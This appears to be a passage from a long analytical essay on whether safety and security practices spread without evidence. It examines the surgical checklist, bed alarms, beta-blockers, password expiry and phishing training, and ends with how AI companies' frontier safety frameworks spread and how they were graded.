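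Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in January 2009. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reported that after the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The results for deaths were weaker in rich countries. Healthy Debate (2015) notes that in Toronto, Seattle, London and Auckland, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant, but complications fell significantly, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent.

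The checklist spread quickly. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks. Ontario required its hospitals to report their checklist use publicly from July 2010, and Canada's accreditation body made checklists compulsory in January 2011. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes hospitals' reported compliance as extraordinarily high. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals said they used the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations.

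Urbach and colleagues explain why some people doubted the original result. The checklist seemed to prevent more deaths than all its components together could, and more than earlier research suggested even perfect care would. Canadian hospitals had also been doing many of the things on it for years, such as marking the surgical site, which accreditation bodies already required.

Ontario's hospitals had adopted checklists at different times, so Urbach's team could compare each hospital before and after its adoption date. They left a gap around that date, so for a hospital that started on 1 July, they compared January to March with October to December. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change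 was statistically significant. Another team then compared about 14,000 operations on children in Ontario before the checklist became compulsory with about 14,000 afterwards, and found no reduction in complications.

The result for adults is inconclusive. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) gives the odds of death after adoption as 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That rules out anything close to a halving of deaths but is consistent with a cut of up to a fifth. If the checklist caused all of the small fall in deaths, it saved about 60 lives in three months, which would be a large benefit for a few minutes' conversation before each operation.

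Urbach and colleagues also point out that none of the 101 hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. This adds very little evidence, because the average hospital had only about eight deaths in three months. Even if the checklist had halved that number, the change would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

### Did Ontario just introduce it badly?

Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. Jason Leitch, clinical director of Scotland's health service, told Global News that the problem was that the hospitals had not implemented it properly, "not that the checklist is garbage". He thought it works only if even the most junior person in the room feels able to raise a concern, which does not happen when staff treat it as a form to tick. Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's development at WHO, called the study "premature and incomplete". He thought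 it measured results too soon, and doubted that teams used the checklist as often as the hospitals reported.

They may be right, because hospitals have a reason to report high compliance when the government publishes the figures, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is talking to someone else. If so, Ontario tested an order to use the checklist but left the checklist itself largely untested. But many hospitals get only an order, or an entry on a list of recommended practices. A publisher who recommends the checklist without providing training should probably expect results closer to Ontario's than to those of the original eight hospitals.

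The reply can also make it impossible for any study to count against the checklist, if supporters attribute every good result to proper use and every bad result to poor use. Supporters could avoid this by defining proper use in advance and having observers record it, so that researchers could see whether the hospitals that used the checklist properly did better. Urbach and colleagues remarked that few of their critics even considered that the checklist might not work. They also said that they had used the same methods as the studies that had found large benefits.

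AHRQ PSNet's (2014) summary of the Ontario study suggests another explanation. Before the checklist, Ontario's patients already did about as well as patients in earlier studies did after it. A hospital whose staff rarely forget antibiotics has little to gain from a reminder to give them. If this is right, the checklist could work well in some places and do almost nothing in others, even if everyone uses it properly.

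### What Scotland and the later studies add

Supporters of the surgical checklist often point to Scotland. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, looked at 6.8 million hospital admissions with surgery. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 0.76 per cent in 2000 to 0.46 per cent in 2014. The timing fits fairly well with the idea that the checklist helped. The death rate hardly changed in the years before the checklist, fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and fell more slowly afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the result.

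That comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes in surgery, though. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes a statement that Scotland introduced the checklist "alongside a number of other surgical safety measures". Gawande, Haynes and Leitch, who co-wrote the study, had also all promoted the checklist or helped to develop it. A repeat analysis by a team with less at stake would be useful.

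Comparing patients whose teams used a checklist with patients whose teams did not can also mislead. In one international study of emergency abdominal surgery, the odds of death were 40 per cent lower with a checklist, after adjustment for other factors. But teams tend to skip the checklist when they are rushing to treat a patient who is close to death. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a hospital in Nepal had not filled in the checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations. If the sickest patients are the least likely to get a checklist, the checklist will appear to save lives even if it does nothing. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records show how sick each patient was.

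Randomised trials would avoid this problem, but they are rare. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies, only two of which were randomised trials. One, by Haugen and colleagues in Norway, introduced the checklist to surgical units in a random order, so that units still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell, but overall deaths did not clearly fall.

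Of the 25 studies, 20 measured complications, which fell significantly in 10 and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18 studies that measured them and rose in one. Three-quarters of the studies in developing countries found a significant fall in deaths, but none in developed countries did. Counting significant results can hide a real effect, as it would have done with streptokinase, but the difference between rich and poor countries fits the idea that the checklist helps most where there is more to improve. Many hospitals trained their staff in teamwork at the same time, so the training may explain some of the improvement.

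More recent reviews have not settled the question. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, none of them randomised. Pooling such studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias they share.

Doctors still generally believe in the checklist. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, links it to fewer complications and deaths in many kinds of surgery. Urbach himself expected checklists to stay and thought they helped surgical teams work together. The evidence suggests that the checklist probably prevents some complications, especially in hospitals with poor results, but is unlikely to halve deaths in a well-run hospital.

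A trial large enough to detect a modest reduction in deaths would be difficult to run. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, a trial needs about 6,600 operations in each group to detect a halving of the death rate from 0.71 per cent. Detecting a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent takes about 290,000 in each group, and more if researchers randomise whole hospitals. Ontario's study was therefore easily large enough to test the original claim but much too small to detect a modest reduction. A new trial would also need hospitals that do not already use the checklist, and few remain in rich countries.

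### Bed alarms

Bed alarms have been tested in more randomised trials than the checklist, and hospitals in many countries still use them. AHRQ's reviewers gave them a medium rating in 2001. Only one of the trials that Pu and colleagues cite came before that review. It was published in 1993, had only 70 patients and found no significant effect. None of the later trials found that alarms reduced falls.

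In Shorr's trial, falls on the wards that promoted alarms changed by 1.09 times as much as on the other wards, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.53. Even on the wards that promoted alarms, patients used them for only about 64 of every 1,000 patient days, against about 2 on the other wards. If, for example, the patients with alarms would otherwise have had a fifth of all the falls, and the alarms prevented half of those, total falls would drop by 10 per cent, which the trial could not rule out.

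*Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* reports a newer trial of wearable sensors, in which the odds of a patient falling were 1.54 times as high with the sensors as without them (confidence interval 0.91 to 2.61). The increase was not statistically significant, but the result does not suggest that the sensors prevent falls.

In *Alarm with care*, published eleven years after Shorr's trial, Turner, McNett and colleagues (2023) still described alarms as common in American hospitals and cited estimates that 90 to 99 per cent of hospitals used them. They blame this partly on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which stopped paying hospitals for injuries from falls during a stay and penalises hospitals that do badly. Hospitals then relied more on unproven measures such as alarms. Nurses also report pressure from managers to use alarms, and fear punishment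 if a patient falls.

This is roughly what the legitimacy view would predict. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* describes American research which found that alarm use depended more on a ward's custom than on a patient's risk of falling. But Turner and colleagues think many nurses may not know how weak the evidence is, in which case they could be using alarms in good faith. They planned a trial in 30 hospital units to test whether education and coaching would reduce alarm use. Ignorance would look like the main cause if telling staff about the evidence were enough to reduce use, but pressure would look more important if use fell only after managers stopped demanding alarms.

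### Beta-blockers around surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, so giving patients these drugs around the time of an operation seemed a sensible way to prevent heart attacks.

DECREASE I, a Dutch trial published in 1999, seemed to confirm this. According to *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery*, it enrolled 112 patients with signs of heart disease who were about to have major blood vessel surgery. Among those who got a beta-blocker, 3.4 per cent had a heart attack or died of heart problems, compared with 34 per cent of the others. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit looked so large.

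According to *Quantity Over Quality*, the practice then spread quickly. AHRQ called it a clear opportunity to improve safety, the National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe practices, and other bodies began to judge hospitals by whether they gave the drugs.

AHRQ reviewers Shojania, Wachter and McDonald (2002) called the evidence for beta-blockers "strong, but not ironclad" in *AHRQ Responds*, a letter to a doctor who wanted a larger trial first. They explained that beta-blockers had ranked near the top partly because the evidence for most other safety practices was so poor. They did not think the practice was ready to become a standard of care, and proposed to promote it while studying the results. But a measure of hospital quality only counts how many patients get the drug, so a hospital could score well without knowing about these reservations.

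In 2008, a much larger trial, POISE, reported results for 8,351 patients randomly given either a beta-blocker called metoprolol or a placebo. The drug prevented some heart attacks, but more of the patients who took it had strokes or died, so a hospital that counted only heart attacks would have thought the practice was a success. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* pools the better trials. Its figures for surgery other than heart surgery imply that for every 10,000 patients who take the drugs, about 139 avoid a heart attack, 47 more die and 28 more have a stroke.

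DECREASE I has since lost much of its credibility because investigators suspected that some data in the DECREASE trials were false. Systems for grading evidence can do little about a false result that nobody has detected. But AHRQ's reviewers could have given DECREASE I less weight because it had only 112 patients and stopped early, and trials that stop early for a large benefit tend to exaggerate it.

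Some doctors think POISE was not a fair test of beta-blockers. *Effects of short-term bisoprolol on perioperative myocardial injury* points out that patients in POISE started on a high dose shortly before surgery, with no gradual build-up, which may have caused dangerously low blood pressure. A lower dose started earlier might be safer. Under the 2014 American guidelines, which *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications* summarises, patients who already take beta-blockers should continue, doctors can consider them for some patients at higher risk, and nobody should start them on the day of surgery.

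AHRQ also changed its advice. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* reports that an updated review in 2013 said beta-blockers were not a safe practice for all surgical patients. The same study found that patients who took beta-blockers were more likely to survive surgery for a broken hip. However, it was not randomised, and the apparent benefit was similar whatever the cause of death. The researchers suggest this may be because the drugs protect the whole body from stress, but it could also be because the patients who took them differed in other ways.

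AHRQ's graded list was still much better than one without grades, because readers could see the evidence behind a rating and reviewers could revise the rating. But the POISE results took seven years to appear, and in that time hospitals had a reason to give beta-blockers to more patients.

### Medical reversals

Beta-blockers are an example of what some doctors call a medical reversal, in which a randomised trial finds an established practice is no better than what came before it or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for reversals in JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017, and in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017.

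The review found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. It excluded 1,373 that tested new practices and 1,229 that tested established ones but had positive or inconclusive results. This left 415 possible reversals. It then dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396.

National guidelines recommended tight, thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots in stroke patients, although there was little trial evidence for this group. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings got a clot, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who did not. Adverse events affected 5 per cent of patients with stockings and 1 per cent of those without.

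The failure rate implied by the 396 reversals depends heavily on which trials are counted. They are 13 per cent of all the trials and 24 per cent of the trials of established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* did the same count for cancer journals and found 64 reversals, 4 per cent of all the trials and 13 per cent of those on established practices.

Researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt, so none of these percentages is the share of all established practices that fail. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 established practices do not work, and that researchers test half of those 100 but only a tenth of the other 900. They would test 50 bad practices and 90 good ones, and 36 per cent of the tested practices would fail, compared with 10 per cent of all practices. Journals may also prefer to publish surprising results, which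 would raise the percentage further. On the other hand, researchers may never test practices that everyone trusts, so the percentages would miss any of those that fail.

The count also includes some weak cases. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. The rest had inconclusive reviews or none. The 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail include two trials of the same heart operation, so the number of different practices is presumably lower than 396.

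Another example is hip protectors, pads that absorb the impact of a fall, which AHRQ's reviewers had put in their second-highest group. In the trial counted as the reversal, 18 of 276 people in the hip-protector group broke a hip, compared with 20 of 285 in the other group. These numbers are roughly consistent with anything from a halving of the risk to a 70 per cent increase, so this trial alone shows very little. A review of other trials also found no significant effect once it left out the studies most likely to be biased.

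Most of the reversals concern drugs, procedures and supplements. Only 30 of them (8 per cent) concern what the researchers call system interventions, which are more like the checklists and policies typical of a safety list.

### How often do plausible measures fail?

Nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate for safety practices from this evidence. The checklist, bed alarms and beta-blockers are well known partly because people argued about them, so they are not a representative sample. They also failed in different ways. The checklist's benefit looks much smaller in rich countries than the first study suggested, bed alarms have shown no clear benefit in any trial, and beta-blockers did more harm than good when given as they were in the POISE trial.

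The evidence shows that failure is common enough to plan for, even when a measure has a sensible mechanism and a favourable first study. It does not show that most plausible measures are useless. Because the failure rate is unknown, a committee deciding whether to recommend an untested measure would do better to consider a range of probabilities than to settle on one. If the measure is worth adopting with only a 30 per cent chance of working, the unknown rate hardly matters. If the chance must be above 70 per cent, the committee would need a trial, because the hospital evidence alone doesn't justify that much confidence.

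## Does experience expose security practices that do not work?

Hospitals can usually count the deaths and falls that a safety practice should prevent. Security breaches are harder to count, because an intruder may copy files without anyone noticing, and a company that does notice may not disclose it. But computers record clicks and logins automatically, which makes some security measures easy to test. Researchers have studied two common ones, forced password changes and training against fraudulent emails.

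### How forced password changes became a rule

Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote its influential password guidance in 2003. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that the guidance recommended using a range of characters and changing passwords every 90 days. In 2017 Burr, by then retired, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret."

Burr did not invent the practice, though. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, cites a 2006 post by the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who traced the practice to 1970s military mainframes that were not connected to any network. Finding a password by trial and error could take months then, so changing it every month may well have been sensible, but the rule stayed in place even as computers became much faster.

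People defended the rule by arguing that a password change interrupts an attacker who is still guessing the password and locks out one who already has it.

Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot examined the first argument in 2015 and concluded that the benefit was minor at best. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the user never changes the password, the attacker is certain to find it. If the user picks a new random password at the start of each of n equal periods, the attacker can cover only 1/n of the possibilities in each period, so

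chance of finding the password within the year = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

With a change every three months, n is 4 and the chance is 68 per cent. More frequent changes reduce it further, but never below about 63 per cent. For an attacker who can try only a tenth of the possibilities in a year, changing the password every three months lowers the chance from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Choosing a longer password would be much more effective.

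The second argument depends on the new password being hard to guess from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, knew of no earlier attempt to measure this, although requiring regular password changes had been standard for more than 25 years. They studied 7,752 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where people had to change their passwords every three months. In 41 per cent of the accounts, someone who knew an old password and could check many guesses would have found a later one. In 17 per cent, fewer than five guesses were enough on average.

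These figures are probably somewhat too high for the university as a whole. Zhang and colleagues started with 10,374 accounts and left out about a quarter, mostly because they could not recover any of those accounts' passwords, which suggests that the passwords were stronger. But even if expiry had worked perfectly for all the accounts they left out, the 41 per cent would fall only to about 31 per cent.

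The study also shows that expiry often worked, since an attacker limited to a handful of guesses would have lost access to most of the accounts. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on what attackers do with a stolen password. Expiry is useless against someone who does all the damage on the first day, but more useful against someone who wants to read a person's email for a year.

Angela Sasse, a security researcher at University College London, published early work on the burden of password rules in 1999. The accountants at BT, the British telecoms company, and not its security staff, had asked for the research because the help-desk costs of password problems were tripling every year. Password expiry may also lead people to choose simpler, weaker passwords because they have to keep inventing new ones. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable passwords from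 a system without expiry.

NIST dropped the rule in 2017 because of the weakness that the North Carolina study had measured. The FAQ for *NIST Special Publication 800-63* explains that people alter their old passwords in common ways that attackers can copy, so expiry gives "a false sense of security" if an attacker has an earlier password. None of this research compared break-ins at organisations with and without expiry. The rule probably has little benefit for a burden that is certainly large, which is a good reason to drop it but does not prove that it never prevented a break-in.

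### How long the rule outlasted the evidence

The British government advised against regular password changes in 2015. A year later Lorrie Cranor, chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked the agency's social media staff why it was telling the public to change passwords often. They answered that it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days (Slashdot, *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says*). The agency's chief information officer asked for research, and Cranor supplied the North Carolina study, by then six years old. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) also reviewed evidence that cast doubt on the standard rules.

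NIST reversed its advice on password expiry in 2017, but its 2013 catalogue of security controls still required a maximum password lifetime, and NIST did not replace that edition until 2020. For those three years, a federal agency could find support for either policy in NIST's publications. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019.

The payment card industry's standard, which businesses that handle card data have to meet, required password changes every 90 days. Its 2022 edition kept that rule for accounts protected only by a password, though it allowed companies to monitor the security of those accounts continuously instead. A company could therefore fail an audit for following NIST's advice five years after NIST had revised it.

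The 2017 wording was also fairly weak. NIST wrote that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes, which in its language is a recommendation. The 2025 revision changed this to "shall not", which is a requirement. However, the rule is in NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which covers people who use government systems, so a private company can still make its staff change their passwords every month.

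The expiry rule stayed on at least one important list for 12 years after the first good measurement, and Hickford told NIST that some security professionals still believed in it in 2024. These dates do not show how many organisations still enforce expiry.

### Trials of phishing training

A phishing email tries to trick people into giving away a password or opening something harmful. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks a link in one sees a short lesson about phishing. Researchers call this embedded training. Many employers also require a general security course every year.

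Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested embedded training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They randomly assigned staff to five groups and sent everyone one test email a month for eight months. People in one group saw only an error page if they clicked. Each of the other four groups got a different kind of lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

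Staff in the four training groups clicked on test emails less often than untrained staff, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the emails people received and other factors, the odds of clicking were 0.905 times as high with training as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). So embedded training very probably reduced clicking in this hospital system, but only slightly.

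How much such an effect helps depends on how many people an attacker emails. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of untrained people click on an email, that training cuts this to 8.3 per cent, and that each person decides independently. If the email goes to ten people, training raises the chance that nobody clicks from 35 to 42 per cent. If it goes to a hundred, someone will almost certainly click, with or without training.

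One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Afterwards, people who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than people who had received one but not finished it. They may have learned something, or people who finish security lessons may be more careful anyway. Among people who got a page to read, the odds of clicking rose by about 18 per cent with each lesson they completed. This is also hard to interpret, because only someone who keeps clicking can complete several lessons.

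The annual course showed no clear benefit. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as staff who had last taken it more than a year ago. Ho and colleagues had no group that had never taken the course, so they could have missed a lasting effect shared by everyone. But earlier research suggests that people forget such lessons within months, so if the course worked, staff who had just taken it should have done better.

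An earlier Swiss trial had even worse results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and showed half of them a training page when they fell for a test email. In the training half, 801 people clicked on two or more test emails, compared with 647 in the other. The page may have made people feel too secure. Of those who remembered it and answered a questionnaire, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe. Employees could close the page, so the trial did not test compulsory lessons.

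Two other measures in the same trial looked much better. Staff who saw a short warning on top of each test email clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 in the group without warnings. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a real filter will miss some dangerous emails. The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and in five months their reports pointed to 252 large, real phishing campaigns. Reporting needs only a few alert employees, whereas training is meant to stop everyone from clicking.

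A follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found more favorable results for training. The improvements were small, however, and people who received a lesson did no better than people who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. The lessons may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, draw a stronger conclusion than their data support. They studied 12,511 staff of an American financial technology firm, some of whom watched training videos or did exercises before receiving a test email. The click rate was 10.5 per cent with training and 9.8 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the untrained group had only 462 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from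 these figures, runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of training to 3.5 points against it. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit found in San Diego, so the two results are compatible.

The untrained group was small because regulations required the firm to train most of its employees. Compulsory training is therefore hard to test, like bed alarms.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 17 test emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked on a test email saw a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. People who clicked on one test email were about twice as likely to click on the next as people who did not, mostly because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing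 the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails, so the design of the lesson may matter a good deal.

### The case for training

Supporters of training can point to studies with much larger improvements. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, made the lessons compulsory for more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by the same group. Anyone who fell for a test email had to finish a short course before going back to work. Within six months, staff fell for the emails half as often.

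That is a reasonable reply to the Swiss trial, which tested only voluntary lessons. But Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and their emails varied widely in difficulty. The most effective one fooled 36 per cent of recipients, and two fooled nobody. The San Diego emails also varied widely, with click rates from 1.8 per cent for one about an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90 per cent, even if its staff had learned nothing.

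Vendors' figures have the same weakness. KnowBe4, whose course UC San Diego Health used for its annual training, reports that the share of its customers' staff who fall for test emails drops from about a third to under 5 per cent after a year of training. Such figures omit staff who leave and companies that give up on the programme. Researchers at Tel Aviv University also concluded that simulated emails work, after experiments at an Israeli institution with about 5,000 employees, but Ho and colleagues object that the study had no true control group.

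Laboratory studies have generally been more favourable to phishing training than field trials. CREST's *Phishing Your Staff* reports that in one such study, simulated phishing had benefits, but some versions harmed people's wellbeing. Volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on a lesson that an office worker would close at once. Together with the field trials, the laboratory results suggest that people can learn to recognise phishing if they pay attention, but that at work they mostly don't.

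Practitioners argue that employees have to recognise the dangerous emails that filters miss. Scott Currie, head of security at UC San Diego Health, helped with the trial there and still relies on both technology and training. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half of them. Even if the filter were 99.9 per cent successful, roughly 15,000 dangerous emails could still get through. This is a good argument for having alert employees, but it would support the training only if the training made them more alert.

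All of these studies counted clicks on test emails, an intermediate measure, and nobody has shown how many real break-ins the training prevents. Ho and colleagues attribute the training's popularity partly to the early favourable research and partly to pressure from industry and regulators for actions that auditors can verify. The US health department recommends monthly phishing tests for medium and large healthcare organisations. A hospital that stopped these tests because of the San Diego trial would spare its staff some annoyance, but would have to justify that decision after the next break-in.

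### Why security claims are hard to refute

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that a shortage of trials is only part of the difficulty. A break-in can show that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack that nobody has thought of might still succeed.

Suppose someone claims that a company has to change its passwords every 90 days to be secure. To refute this, a critic would need to find a company that is secure without doing so. The critic might find one that has had no known break-ins for ten years, but a defender of the rule can always say that the company was lucky or that it has not noticed the intruder. Since nobody can show that any company is secure, nobody can refute the claim.

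The claim that a set of security measures is *enough* is much easier to refute, because a single break-in disproves it. A new kind of attack is therefore a reason to add a measure, but no observation counts as a reason to remove one. Herley thought that mistakes would accumulate as a result, and that experts would have no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

NIST withdrew its recommendation for forced password changes only a year later, even though nobody had refuted the claim in the form Herley describes. Someone defending the practice could still say that a company without password expiry is insecure and has not found out yet. The critics succeeded by asking narrower questions that could be answered, such as how often the new password can be guessed from the old one, and how much a change slows down an attacker who is guessing.

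Critics of password expiry could also point to the time and money it used up. In 2009 Herley had objected to giving every user a daily task to spare 0.01 per cent of them a modest harm once a year. If the task takes one minute a day, 10,000 users spend about 60,000 hours a year on it to protect one person from that harm. This argument works even if the measure is occasionally useful, so critics don't have to prove that it is unnecessary. It worked well against password expiry because everyone who used a computer at work felt the burden, and BT's accountants could see the expense in the help-desk budget. A measure that takes up an hour a month for a few specialists would probably attract much less scrutiny.

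The reversal also needed an organisation with the authority to make it. The North Carolina study had been available since 2010, but a security manager who acted on it alone would have failed audits based on NIST's catalogue. Herley's argument is right about claims that a measure is necessary for security. It does not apply to claims that a measure reduces break-ins by some amount, because a trial could refute them, although for rare attacks the trial might take centuries.

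### Too much advice, and the measures with evidence

For a 2020 study, Elissa Redmiles and colleagues collected 1,264 online documents of security advice for ordinary users and found 374 different recommendations. The 41 security professionals who assessed these recommendations considered 89 per cent of them effective and placed 118 among the top five things a user should do.

This is consistent with Herley's claim that experts have no good way to rank measures. But the data come from one point in time, so they do not show that the advice grows and never shrinks. The ratings are also opinions. Many of the 374 recommendations may well be effective, but a user who has time for only five gets little help from a list in which 118 are rated among the top five.

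Some security measures are supported by evidence. Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed studies of security controls in 2023 and found that the most effective was consistently reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, followed by installing security updates promptly. Companies that moved their email to cloud services also made fewer insurance claims.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, protected individual accounts well. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of an account takeover by about 99 per cent. Microsoft sells the technology, and customers who turn it on may be more careful in other ways, but that extra care alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The technology protected whole organisations less well, because companies often left some accounts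 without it.

Woods and Seymour concluded that how well a company implements a security measure matters more than whether it has the measure. An auditor who only checks that a company has multi-factor authentication would miss any accounts left without it, just as Ontario's compliance figures could not show whether surgical teams were actually using the checklist.

Part of this evidence comes from insurers, who are unusually well placed to learn from experience. They ask customers which security measures they have and later find out which customers suffer a costly break-in, so they can compare failures with successes, as Denrell recommends. The comparison is not randomised, and a company that installs updates quickly is probably well run in other respects. It also requires many customers and a steady supply of claims, so it works for common attacks but would reveal very little about a disaster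 that has not happened yet.

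## Which organisational practices of AI companies have spread without evidence?

The leading AI companies want to prevent disasters that have not happened yet, so they have no insurance claims to learn from. Yet within about three years they have come to share several organisational practices. Four of the most prominent are frontier safety frameworks, system cards, safety cases and outside assessment. Nobody has measured whether any of the four reduces harm. The evidence on whether they change what companies do is better, at least for frameworks.

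### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The company promises to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic, where he now works, published the first such policy that September. OpenAI introduced its own in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish frameworks. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), there were at least 12 frameworks by November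 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Six companies that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published one when SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, checked.

All three of DiMaggio and Powell's pressures seem to have helped the frameworks spread. Rivals copied Anthropic, a small professional community promoted the frameworks, and governments first asked for them and then, in California and the European Union, required them by law.

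Companies were also meant to copy each other. Anthropic (2026) hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. It also expected that a published policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would produce evidence of danger that it could take to governments. Karnofsky hoped that lawmakers would find it easier to require a measure once several developers had adopted it. He reports that policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry down. Wide adoption is good evidence that a practice is feasible in this sense, but it does not show that the practice prevents harm.

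### What the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score ran from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

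Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The companies did fairly well at specifying who decides whether a model may go ahead. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. None proved that its safeguards would be good enough for the thresholds it had set.

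A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues infer that much stronger frameworks are feasible now. That may be true, but such a company would have copied dozens of commitments without knowing which of them reduce harm.

Stelling and colleagues stress that they score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. A company could earn a high mark for defining thresholds and then set them so high that dangerous models pass. It could also promise outside audits and hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for outside audit even though its policy limited the yearly review to checking whether the company had followed its own procedures.

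The study also scores the documents without checking whether companies follow them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation Stelling and colleagues consider is that these companies can promise more because they are under less pressure to deliver. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

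The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the effectiveness of AI companies' risk management frameworks as uncertain. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply, partly because most frameworks are new and no standard audit exists. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks also usually lack explicit numerical limits on risk. The report still describes them as the most detailed voluntary risk management that AI companies have.

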